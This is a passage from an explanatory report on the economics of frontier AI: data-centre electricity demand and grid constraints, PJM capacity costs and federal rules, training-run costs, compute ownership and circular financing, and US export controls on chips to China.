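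Many applicants for grid connections withdraw. A developer can apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever it gets power first. Data centres also tend to ask for larger connections than they need at the start, since they fill up with servers gradually (IEA). Utilities have little way of telling which requests are real.

Equipment makers face the same uncertainty. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Orders rose 70% in 2025, though data centres were not the direct cause. Like the memory makers, who also fear a glut, the manufacturers are expanding existing factories but building few new ones.

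Permits and local opposition add further delays. A transmission line may need approval from every county it crosses, and gas turbines need air-pollution permits. In Memphis, xAI ran portable turbines at its first Colossus site before it had permits for them, and in 2025 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, threatened to sue. Opponents elsewhere are trying to halt or ban data-centre construction. They have not stopped the boom. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* counts $160 billion of American data-centre projects that developers planned to start in the last quarter of 2026.

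### How much electricity data centres will use

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of global electricity demand, given as 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of global demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the industry publisher Enlit reports that the IEA expects it to triple to 465 TWh by 2030.

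A year earlier the IEA had forecast 945 TWh for 2030. Technology companies have greatly increased their spending since then, but shortages of chips and electrical equipment have also worsened. The agency therefore left its central forecast almost unchanged and lowered its most aggressive scenario for the next few years. It is much less certain about the longer term; its 2025 scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh.

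Much of that range comes from two opposing trends. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. Over ten years, a small change in either trend compounds into a very large difference.

American forecasts vary even more. In 2024, the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated from equipment shipments that American data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The range depends mainly on how many accelerators companies install and how heavily they use them. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, projects that data centres could account for 33% of the electricity used in commercial buildings by 2050, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and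 the US Grid*.

Grid operators start their demand forecasts from what customers request. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington DC. It says data-centre demand in its region could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). At 80% utilisation, the added data centres would use about 490 TWh a year, slightly more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

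British proposals look even less plausible. The 140 data centres that developers have proposed could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. On the assumptions in the one-gigawatt example, the IEA's forecast implies about 66 gigawatts of extra peak demand worldwide by 2030. Britain would have to host three-quarters of that for all 140 to be built by then. Forecasts based on applications are best read as upper limits, and those based on equipment are more informative for the next few years.

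### Ways round the grid

Developers in a hurry can generate their own electricity, usually from gas. A site without a grid connection has to cover breakdowns, maintenance and sudden swings in demand by itself, so it needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its peak demand, according to the IEA. The one-gigawatt example, which needs 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, would require 1.6 to 2.0 gigawatts of generators. Generating power on site saves no time if the developer has to wait five years for large turbines. Smaller turbines and engines can arrive sooner but usually produce more expensive power.

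Proposals again far exceed construction. American developers have proposed 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power (Kauf), but satellite images show clearing or building at about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Batteries can smooth rapid swings in power and carry a site through brief shortages. A 4.8 gigawatt-hour battery could run the example site for four hours, which would cover the evening peak but not a windless week. The IEA projects 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries at data centres by 2030.

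Nuclear contracts do less to get data centres powered quickly than their publicity suggests. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) lists agreements by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft has a 20-year contract to buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner is restarting. If the reactor ran 90% of the time, it would produce about 6.6 TWh a year, 78% of what the example site uses. But it will feed the PJM grid, so a new data centre that relied on it would still need a grid connection. Developers have also contracted for 45 gigawatts of small reactors (*The IEA Weighs in*), most of which use designs that nobody has yet built commercially.

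The cheapest way for a data centre to get power from a crowded grid is to use less when demand is highest. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new large users if those users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at times of peak demand. For a site that costs $10 billion a year to own, losing 0.25% of its output would cost about $25 million, while a month's delay would cost twenty times as much.

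A data centre operator can save a checkpoint and pause a training run, but would need to send a chatbot's requests to another site to keep it answering. Some grid operators already offer interruptible connections. The federal regulator has approved one such service in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States (Utility Dive). Savalia expects customers who can reduce demand on request to get power sooner (*What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, 2026).

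### Who pays in the PJM region

PJM holds regular auctions in which power-station owners promise that their plants will be available when demand is highest. Every winning plant gets the same price, so new demand can raise what customers pay for plants that were already running. Suppose customers need 130,000 megawatts at $200 per megawatt-day, which costs $9.5 billion a year. New data centres then add 5,000 megawatts and push the price up to $300. The annual total rises by $5.3 billion. The data centres pay only about $550 million of that increase, while existing customers pay $4.7 billion more for the same capacity.

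Prices in PJM's July 2026 capacity auction hit the cap, and the region still fell further short of its reserve target, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's cost to data centres, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The data centres' share over the four auctions is up to about $480 for each of the region's 66 million residents, although businesses pay part of it directly.

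Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM itself. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts and has a commercial interest in the model. The two explanations are compatible. Data centres increased demand, and a badly designed auction could have made customers pay too much for the increase.

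Where a grid has spare capacity, more demand can lower everyone's bill by spreading the fixed costs of lines and power stations over more customers, but PJM has little capacity to spare.

States have responded with special tariffs for large users. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections there fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Such tariffs protect households if a project fails and remove speculative applications from the queue, but they don't stop auction prices from rising when the demand is real.

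### The federal rules

The federal government regulates wholesale power markets and transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. Connecting a large data centre involves both levels of government. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take charge of connecting large users to transmission lines. On 18 June 2026 FERC took the narrower step of ordering six regional grid operators to reform or justify their terms for such customers, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the orders as a "short leash" for the operators.

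PJM proposed that in a shortage it would first cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

On 16 November PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). A joint review would let engineers match a data centre with a nearby power plant, but it would not shorten the wait for transformers or turbines.

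PJM also planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of capacity. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction due to open on 30 September (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large users. Analysts at the bank Jefferies say the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

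The Department of Energy wants PJM to track whether each data-centre project opens, is scaled back or is cancelled, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This matters because, if PJM had bought the full 6,800 megawatts before the reduction to 630, households might have paid for power stations to serve data centres that nobody built.

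### China, Europe and the Gulf

China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States, with about 430 gigawatts added in 2024 compared with roughly 50. Most of the Chinese total was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their full capacity, but even a third of that total would be a large lead. The state also builds long-distance lines to carry power from the west to eastern cities, and it encourages companies to put data centres in the west. But China's AI developers are short of advanced chips, mainly because of export controls.

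Europe has expensive power and long waits for grid connections. Electricity for energy-intensive industry costs about twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and much more than in China, according to pv magazine's *Global electricity demand to rise in 2026 as renewables lead, says IEA* (2025). At the example site, paying $120 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 would add only 5% to the yearly cost. The wait of seven to ten years for a connection in Frankfurt, London or Amsterdam is therefore a much greater handicap than the price. Developers can build farther away, for example in the Nordic countries, if their users can tolerate slightly slower responses.

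Gulf states have sunshine and cheap gas, and their governments often control the land, the utility and the permits, so a favoured project can move quickly. Abu Dhabi is building a campus planned for five gigawatts. Such projects depend on American permission to import the chips, and on peace. The IEA calls the continuing crisis in the Strait of Hormuz the "largest energy shock in history" (Evans, 2026). Local data centres can run on Gulf gas without shipping it through the strait, but much imported equipment normally arrives that way. The IEA also notes that combatants have attacked data centres in conflict zones.

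### Is power or chip supply the binding limit?

Companies that already have chips often describe power as the limit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in stock and no powered buildings to put them in. Broadcom's Hock Tan likewise worried that customers would not be ready to install their chips on time. Waiting times support this view, since a turbine or a new power line takes longer to get than a data centre takes to build.

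The opposing argument is that money can solve a shortage of electricity more easily than a shortage of chips. AI companies can afford to pay several times the normal price for electricity, so they can outbid other users, generate their own or move to another region. They can't buy memory that the three manufacturers haven't made. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, and TSMC can't meet demand for its processor wafers.

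Idle stock would be the clearest evidence of whether power or chips are limiting data centres. Large numbers of accelerators in warehouses would mean that power was the limit, and finished buildings with a power connection but no servers would mean that chips were. Companies rarely publish either figure. Chip sales don't show which is the limit, because some delivered chips may wait months for power.

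Current prices and forecasts suggest that chips, more than power, limit the world's total data-centre capacity. Memory chip prices have risen severalfold, while utilities in the PJM region, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, have lowered their forecasts of electricity demand. The lower forecasts are weaker evidence than the prices, because they could also mean that developers gave up waiting for grid connections. Power more often determines where and when a site opens.

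If demand for AI keeps growing, companies that secured power early could have the same advantage towards the end of the decade that early buyers of memory have today. The main new memory factories should start production in 2028, but a gas turbine ordered now would arrive around the end of 2031.

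## What it costs to build a frontier model, and who can pay

A developer that rents accelerators pays for the whole supply chain, from lithography machines to electricity, in one price per chip-hour. That price and the model's size are enough to roughly estimate the cost of a training run.

### The cost of one training run

For each token of training text, a model uses every active weight in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the corrections takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six in all. A model that uses two trillion weights for each token and trains on 83 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁷ operations. The run costs

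Cost = operations / (effective speed × 3,600) × hourly price

Effective speed is the number of useful operations a chip completes each second. It is well below the advertised peak because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips. A chip with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, completes 10¹⁵ per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 278 million chip-hours. It costs about $830 million at $3 per chip-hour, and 100,000 chips finish it in 116 days.

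| Illustrative case | Chip-hours | Cost | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 278 million | $833 million | 116 |
| Effective speed 20% lower | 347 million | $1.04 billion | 145 |
| Price of $2 an hour | 278 million | $556 million | 116 |
| Failures force 10% extra work | 306 million | $917 million | 127 |
| Ten times the operations | 2.78 billion | $8.3 billion | 1,157 |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Another hundredfold increase from the base case would cost $83 billion if chip speed and price stayed the same. Developers can only keep up such growth if chips become much faster and cheaper.

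Few developers could rent 100,000 chips for only 116 days. Clusters of that size usually come with contracts lasting years, and three years at $3 per chip-hour would cost $7.9 billion. The $830 million figure is realistic only for a company with enough other work to fill the cluster for the rest of the contract.

### What the sum leaves out

DeepSeek used the same formula in its 2024 technical report on the V3 model, multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by $2 to get $5.6 million. The figure made headlines as the price of a nearly frontier model, though DeepSeek had stated in the report that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

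Experiments and other development work can cost far more than the final training run. Engineers test ideas on small models, generate synthetic data and train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. For the final runs, Epoch AI estimated the cloud cost of training each model OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025, leaving out the trial runs that prepared for it. If the same 10% applied to the $830 million run, the developer's research and development compute would cost $8.3 billion. That ratio comes from one company in one year, so it's only a guide to the scale.

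Newer accounts give company totals but not the cost of individual training runs. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) describes audited accounts showing that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.1 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that the *Financial Times* reported the same totals. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development, including $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft, presumably for computing. The other $8.6 billion had to cover researchers' pay, data and other suppliers.

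Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

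| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute to serve users | All operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $10.6 billion (Microsoft only) | about $6.0 billion (Microsoft only) | $34.0 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $314 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $312 million |

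Staff cost MiniMax $48 million and Z.ai $72 million, so both spent at least twice as much on research compute as on people.

### Margins along the chain

The price of a chip-hour includes the profits of every company that helped supply the chip. The gross margins of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML can't be added together, because each applies to a smaller sum than the one before. In the table, a customer spends $100 on Nvidia chips. The payments to TSMC and ASML are illustrative. The ASML payment is the share of the cost of ASML's machines that TSMC writes off against these chips.

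| Company | Payment received | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $100.00 | 74.8% | $74.80 |
| TSMC | $8.00 | 66.4% | $5.31 |
| ASML | $0.50 | 57.5% | $0.29 |

The three companies keep about $80 of the $100 as gross profit, from which they pay for research and other overheads. Nvidia earns nearly all of that profit. ASML has a complete monopoly, but its margin makes up less than $1 of the $100.

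A price increase early in the supply chain can be larger by the time it reaches the customer. To keep its margin at 74.8%, Nvidia would have to raise its price by $3.97 for every extra dollar it paid for parts.

A company that develops its own chip still pays TSMC and the memory makers, but replaces Nvidia's margin with that of a design partner such as Broadcom. If the parts cost $25, the partner charges $50 for the finished chip, and the chip does 70% of the work of a $100 Nvidia chip, the same work costs $71, a saving of $29. If design and software cost $2 billion, the company breaks even once it has replaced about $7 billion of Nvidia chips, so a start-up that needs only $500 million of chips would not recover those costs. Servers are about 60% of the cost of owning a data centre, so the saving on the whole site is at most 17%, which is still a large sum for Google.

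### Who owns the compute and who uses it

According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, the five largest hyperscalers together own 71% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, including about 25% owned by Google. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from its TPUs, while the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a ranking of chip owners doesn't show two of the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents.

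| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

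The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between frontier research, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is therefore uncertain. OpenAI's growth is better documented because the company publishes its capacity in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts that to a 17-fold increase in computing power.

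If each H100-equivalent delivered 400 trillion useful operations a second, OpenAI's December 2025 fleet could have finished the 10²⁷-operation run in about 17 days. The largest developers can now complete a run of that size easily, with far more computing capacity left for experiments than a rival with one cluster.

Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably still goes to users other than the leading developers. Those developers have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can make chips.

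### Where the money comes from

The largest owners are still buying. The 2026 plans below come from *Fortune*'s October report *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |

The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that hyperscalers' capital spending would pass $1 trillion in 2027.

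Even these companies are running out of spare cash. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June projection that combined capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. By October, The Next Web was reporting that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on operations and building than they took in. They have other profitable businesses and can borrow cheaply, so they can continue for some time.

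OpenAI relies more on investors. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The July investor presentation that put OpenAI's computing bill at $856 billion also projected a total cash burn of $278 billion, Stan reports. Customers would have to pay for most of the computing, and OpenAI would have to raise the rest.

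Anthropic's revenue now covers most of its costs. The company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. It has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised since its founding, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded in an August analysis of Anthropic that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

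That conclusion depends on investors' mood. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell more than 30% in October, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

### Circular financing

Some of the money comes from the companies that sell the chips and computing. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a longer circle, in which one company invests in a second, the second invests in a third, and the third invests in the first.

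Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic is a short circle:

1. Amazon committed up to $25 billion for new Anthropic shares, with $5 billion paid at the start, according to InterCapital.
2. Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036.
3. Amazon builds data centres and buys Trainium chips to meet that order. It records Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue.
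4. As Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, Amazon buys more shares.
5. When Anthropic's valuation rises, so does the value of Amazon's stake.

Amazon also buys Anthropic's models, as do Google and Microsoft (Forlini), so some of the money circulates a second time. But the $25 billion covers only 23% of the minimum Anthropic must pay, and the other $85 billion has to come from customers or other investors.

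Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to a loan. Anthropic is leasing about $161 billion of Google's TPU systems through Broadcom over five years (Parekh), and Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing.

Suppliers in many industries help customers pay. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers have financed airlines. A supplier often understands the equipment and the customer's plans better than a bank does. The case for this kind of financing is strongest where most of the customer's revenue comes from outside the circle of suppliers and investors, and on present figures it does. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice its compute bill. SoftBank and Microsoft, both large investors in OpenAI, paid the company $1.17 billion in 2025 (Zitron), about 9% of its revenue.

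The main danger is that several losses would come at once. If demand for Claude collapsed, Amazon would lose cloud revenue and much of the value of its stake in Anthropic, and it would be left with empty data centres. Amazon's sales to Anthropic and the rise in its stake both depend on that demand, so an investor who treats them as two separate successes underestimates the risk. Telecom suppliers suffered this kind of combined loss after 2000. Lucent and Nortel had lent heavily to new phone companies, and many of those borrowers went bankrupt just as equipment orders were drying up.

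The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling chip rents, which are early signs of strain. These reports are hard to reconcile with suppliers' accounts of a shortage, though some customers may have chips in the wrong place or of the wrong generation. Falling rents would hurt lenders most, because the chips that secure their loans would earn less.

Circular financing also gives suppliers influence over which developers grow. Frost and colleagues find that from 2020 to 2024, American technology giants took part in nearly 70% of deals for companies developing AI models. A start-up without such an investor must raise money elsewhere and then wait for chips.

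The size of these circles is hard to measure. Cen and colleagues built a public map of about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents. The map can show that a circle exists, but it leaves out private deals, and a deal announced in a press release may never lead to a payment. For the AI industry as a whole, circular financing looks like ordinary vendor finance on an unusually large scale. It is safe while revenue from outside the circles keeps growing, but it would make a downturn considerably worse.

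### Reaching the frontier

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, makes the best-known argument that these costs will concentrate the market. Training is a fixed cost, while serving one more user costs comparatively little. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on research can recover it by charging 100 million customers $100 a year each, but with only five million customers it would have to charge $2,000. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra describe competition between the leading developers as fierce, but warn that a few of them could come to dominate the market, and that companies active in several layers of the supply chain could use their position in one to gain an advantage in another.

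Frost and colleagues add that young, innovative industries often begin with intense competition and end with few firms. They note that big integrated companies can also be more efficient, so concentration may lower costs for a time.

OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which is some evidence against a simple link between compute and leadership. But its total computing capacity grew more than fourfold that year, and it could use the capacity not needed for that training run for experiments and for serving users. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

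AI that does AI research could make compute matter more, because a competitor that hires away researchers or copies a published method still can't copy a million accelerators running experiments day and night. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if this plan fails.

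At present, compute largely determines who can reach the frontier. Entry costs at least several billion dollars a year, and the developers already there are spending tens of billions.

### Following it

Matching a frontier model later is much cheaper than building it first, because a given level of capability needs less compute each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after one year the $833 million run would cost about $295 million, even if chip prices stayed the same.

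A follower also avoids many failed experiments, because the leader's product shows what is possible and published papers often explain how. If 90% of research compute goes to finding out what works, skipping half of that work saves more than the final run costs.

Distillation saves even more. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. These worked examples would have been expensive to discover by trial and error. The method needs a stronger model to learn from, so a company that is behind can't use it to take the lead. The leading companies also forbid it in their terms of service, and can hide their models' reasoning or block accounts that send suspiciously many questions.

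Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. The difference in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to keep its advantage unless its models keep improving, because similar abilities become widely available in less than a year.

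MiniMax and Z.ai, which trail the leading developers, spent about $190 million and $370 million a year, respectively, on research compute, compared with Anthropic's $4.1 billion or so in 2025. The gap in revenue was proportionally larger. MiniMax took in $53 million in nine months and Z.ai $27 million in six, while Anthropic took in $4.6 billion over the year. Location, brand and low prices explain some of this difference, but it still suggests that customers pay heavily for the best available model, and that being a few months behind hurts a developer's business much more than its benchmark scores.

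### Serving users at scale

A company that downloads an open-weight model for free still has to pay for the chips to run it. Suppose 100 million people each generate 10,000 tokens a day, and one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second. The company needs about 11,600 chips on average and perhaps 23,000 to handle peak hours. At $3 per chip per hour, 23,000 chips cost about $600 million a year.

If each of those people used agents that generated a million tokens a day, the bill would rise to $61 billion, more than 70 times the cost of the example training run. Better software and larger batches can reduce the number of chips needed, but this cost, unlike the cost of training, grows with use.

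Running finished models for customers is in principle easier to finance than research. A company can start with a few hundred chips and add more as customers arrive, provided each customer pays more than they cost to serve. Free users make this harder. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running finished models.

When chips are scarce, a follower with a good model and willing customers can still lose those customers to slow responses or usage limits if its supplier has promised the next year's accelerators to someone else.

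## Export controls and China's separate supply chain

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The United States has used them since October 2022 to keep advanced AI hardware out of China, with partial support from the Netherlands and Japan. These controls are the largest test so far of what happens when governments withhold a lower layer of the supply chain from a country with the money, engineers and electricity to use it.

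### Controls on chips and on machines

One set of US rules stops Chinese companies from buying advanced accelerators, and another stops Chinese factories from buying the machines to make them. Each would be weak without the other. If the US had banned only the chips, Chinese factories could have bought the best machines and taken over Nvidia's customers, while a ban on the machines alone would have let Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia.

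The accelerator rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rules restricted chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added limits on performance per square millimetre.

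Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory about 20% faster, so it is well suited to generating text for users. The rules did not limit memory speed. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China as well.

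Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made entirely abroad can need an American licence if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories contain machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, and engineers lay out most advanced chips with American design software. A chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence. When BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries in October 2023, foundries needed a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A foundry that refused to comply would risk fines and the loss of American tools and spare parts, without which it could not run for long.

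### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first US rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered both chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began to require export licences for ASML's better immersion machines, the generation before EUV, and it added two more models in 2024.

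In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and blacklisted another 140 organisations, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a licensing system for advanced chips that would have applied worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

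American policy on Nvidia's weaker chips changed direction several times. The government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, agreed in July to grant them, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory and has almost seven times the H20's TPP. Under a rule of 15 January 2026, BIS reviews each licence application individually instead of presuming it will refuse. According to the notice in the Federal Register, exporters must certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that making it for China will not take foundry capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government also raised tariffs on the same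 class of chips, so the tariff applies to chips from Taiwan when they enter the United States for testing. Nvidia still cannot sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

The newest rules took effect on 19 November 2026 and deal mainly with rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's fleet. The limit applies across linked sites, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's access between several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need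 a licence, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also formally rescinds most of the 2025 worldwide framework.

### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment and phones, designs the leading Chinese accelerators. Its Ascend 910C joins two processor dies and performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 80% of an H100's rate and about a third of a Blackwell GPU's. Its performance in practice may be lower, since researchers at DeepSeek reportedly found that it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance in inference.

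Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, with 384 of these chips, could perform about 1.7 times as many operations per second as the 72-GPU Nvidia rack then on sale. It needed 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia rack, so each operation used about 2.3 times as much electricity. China can supply the extra power because its electricity supply is growing quickly.

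CANN is Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, but it has far fewer outside developers to find its faults. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. But the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia's chips for training after persistent failures, keeping Ascend for inference. Software problems therefore slow Chinese developers who switch to Ascend, but no longer prevent large training runs.

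SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines, using several exposures on immersion machines to print the finest layers. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI processors worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. SMIC's next process appeared in a Huawei phone chip in late 2025. TechInsights judged the process better than the previous one but still behind the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020.

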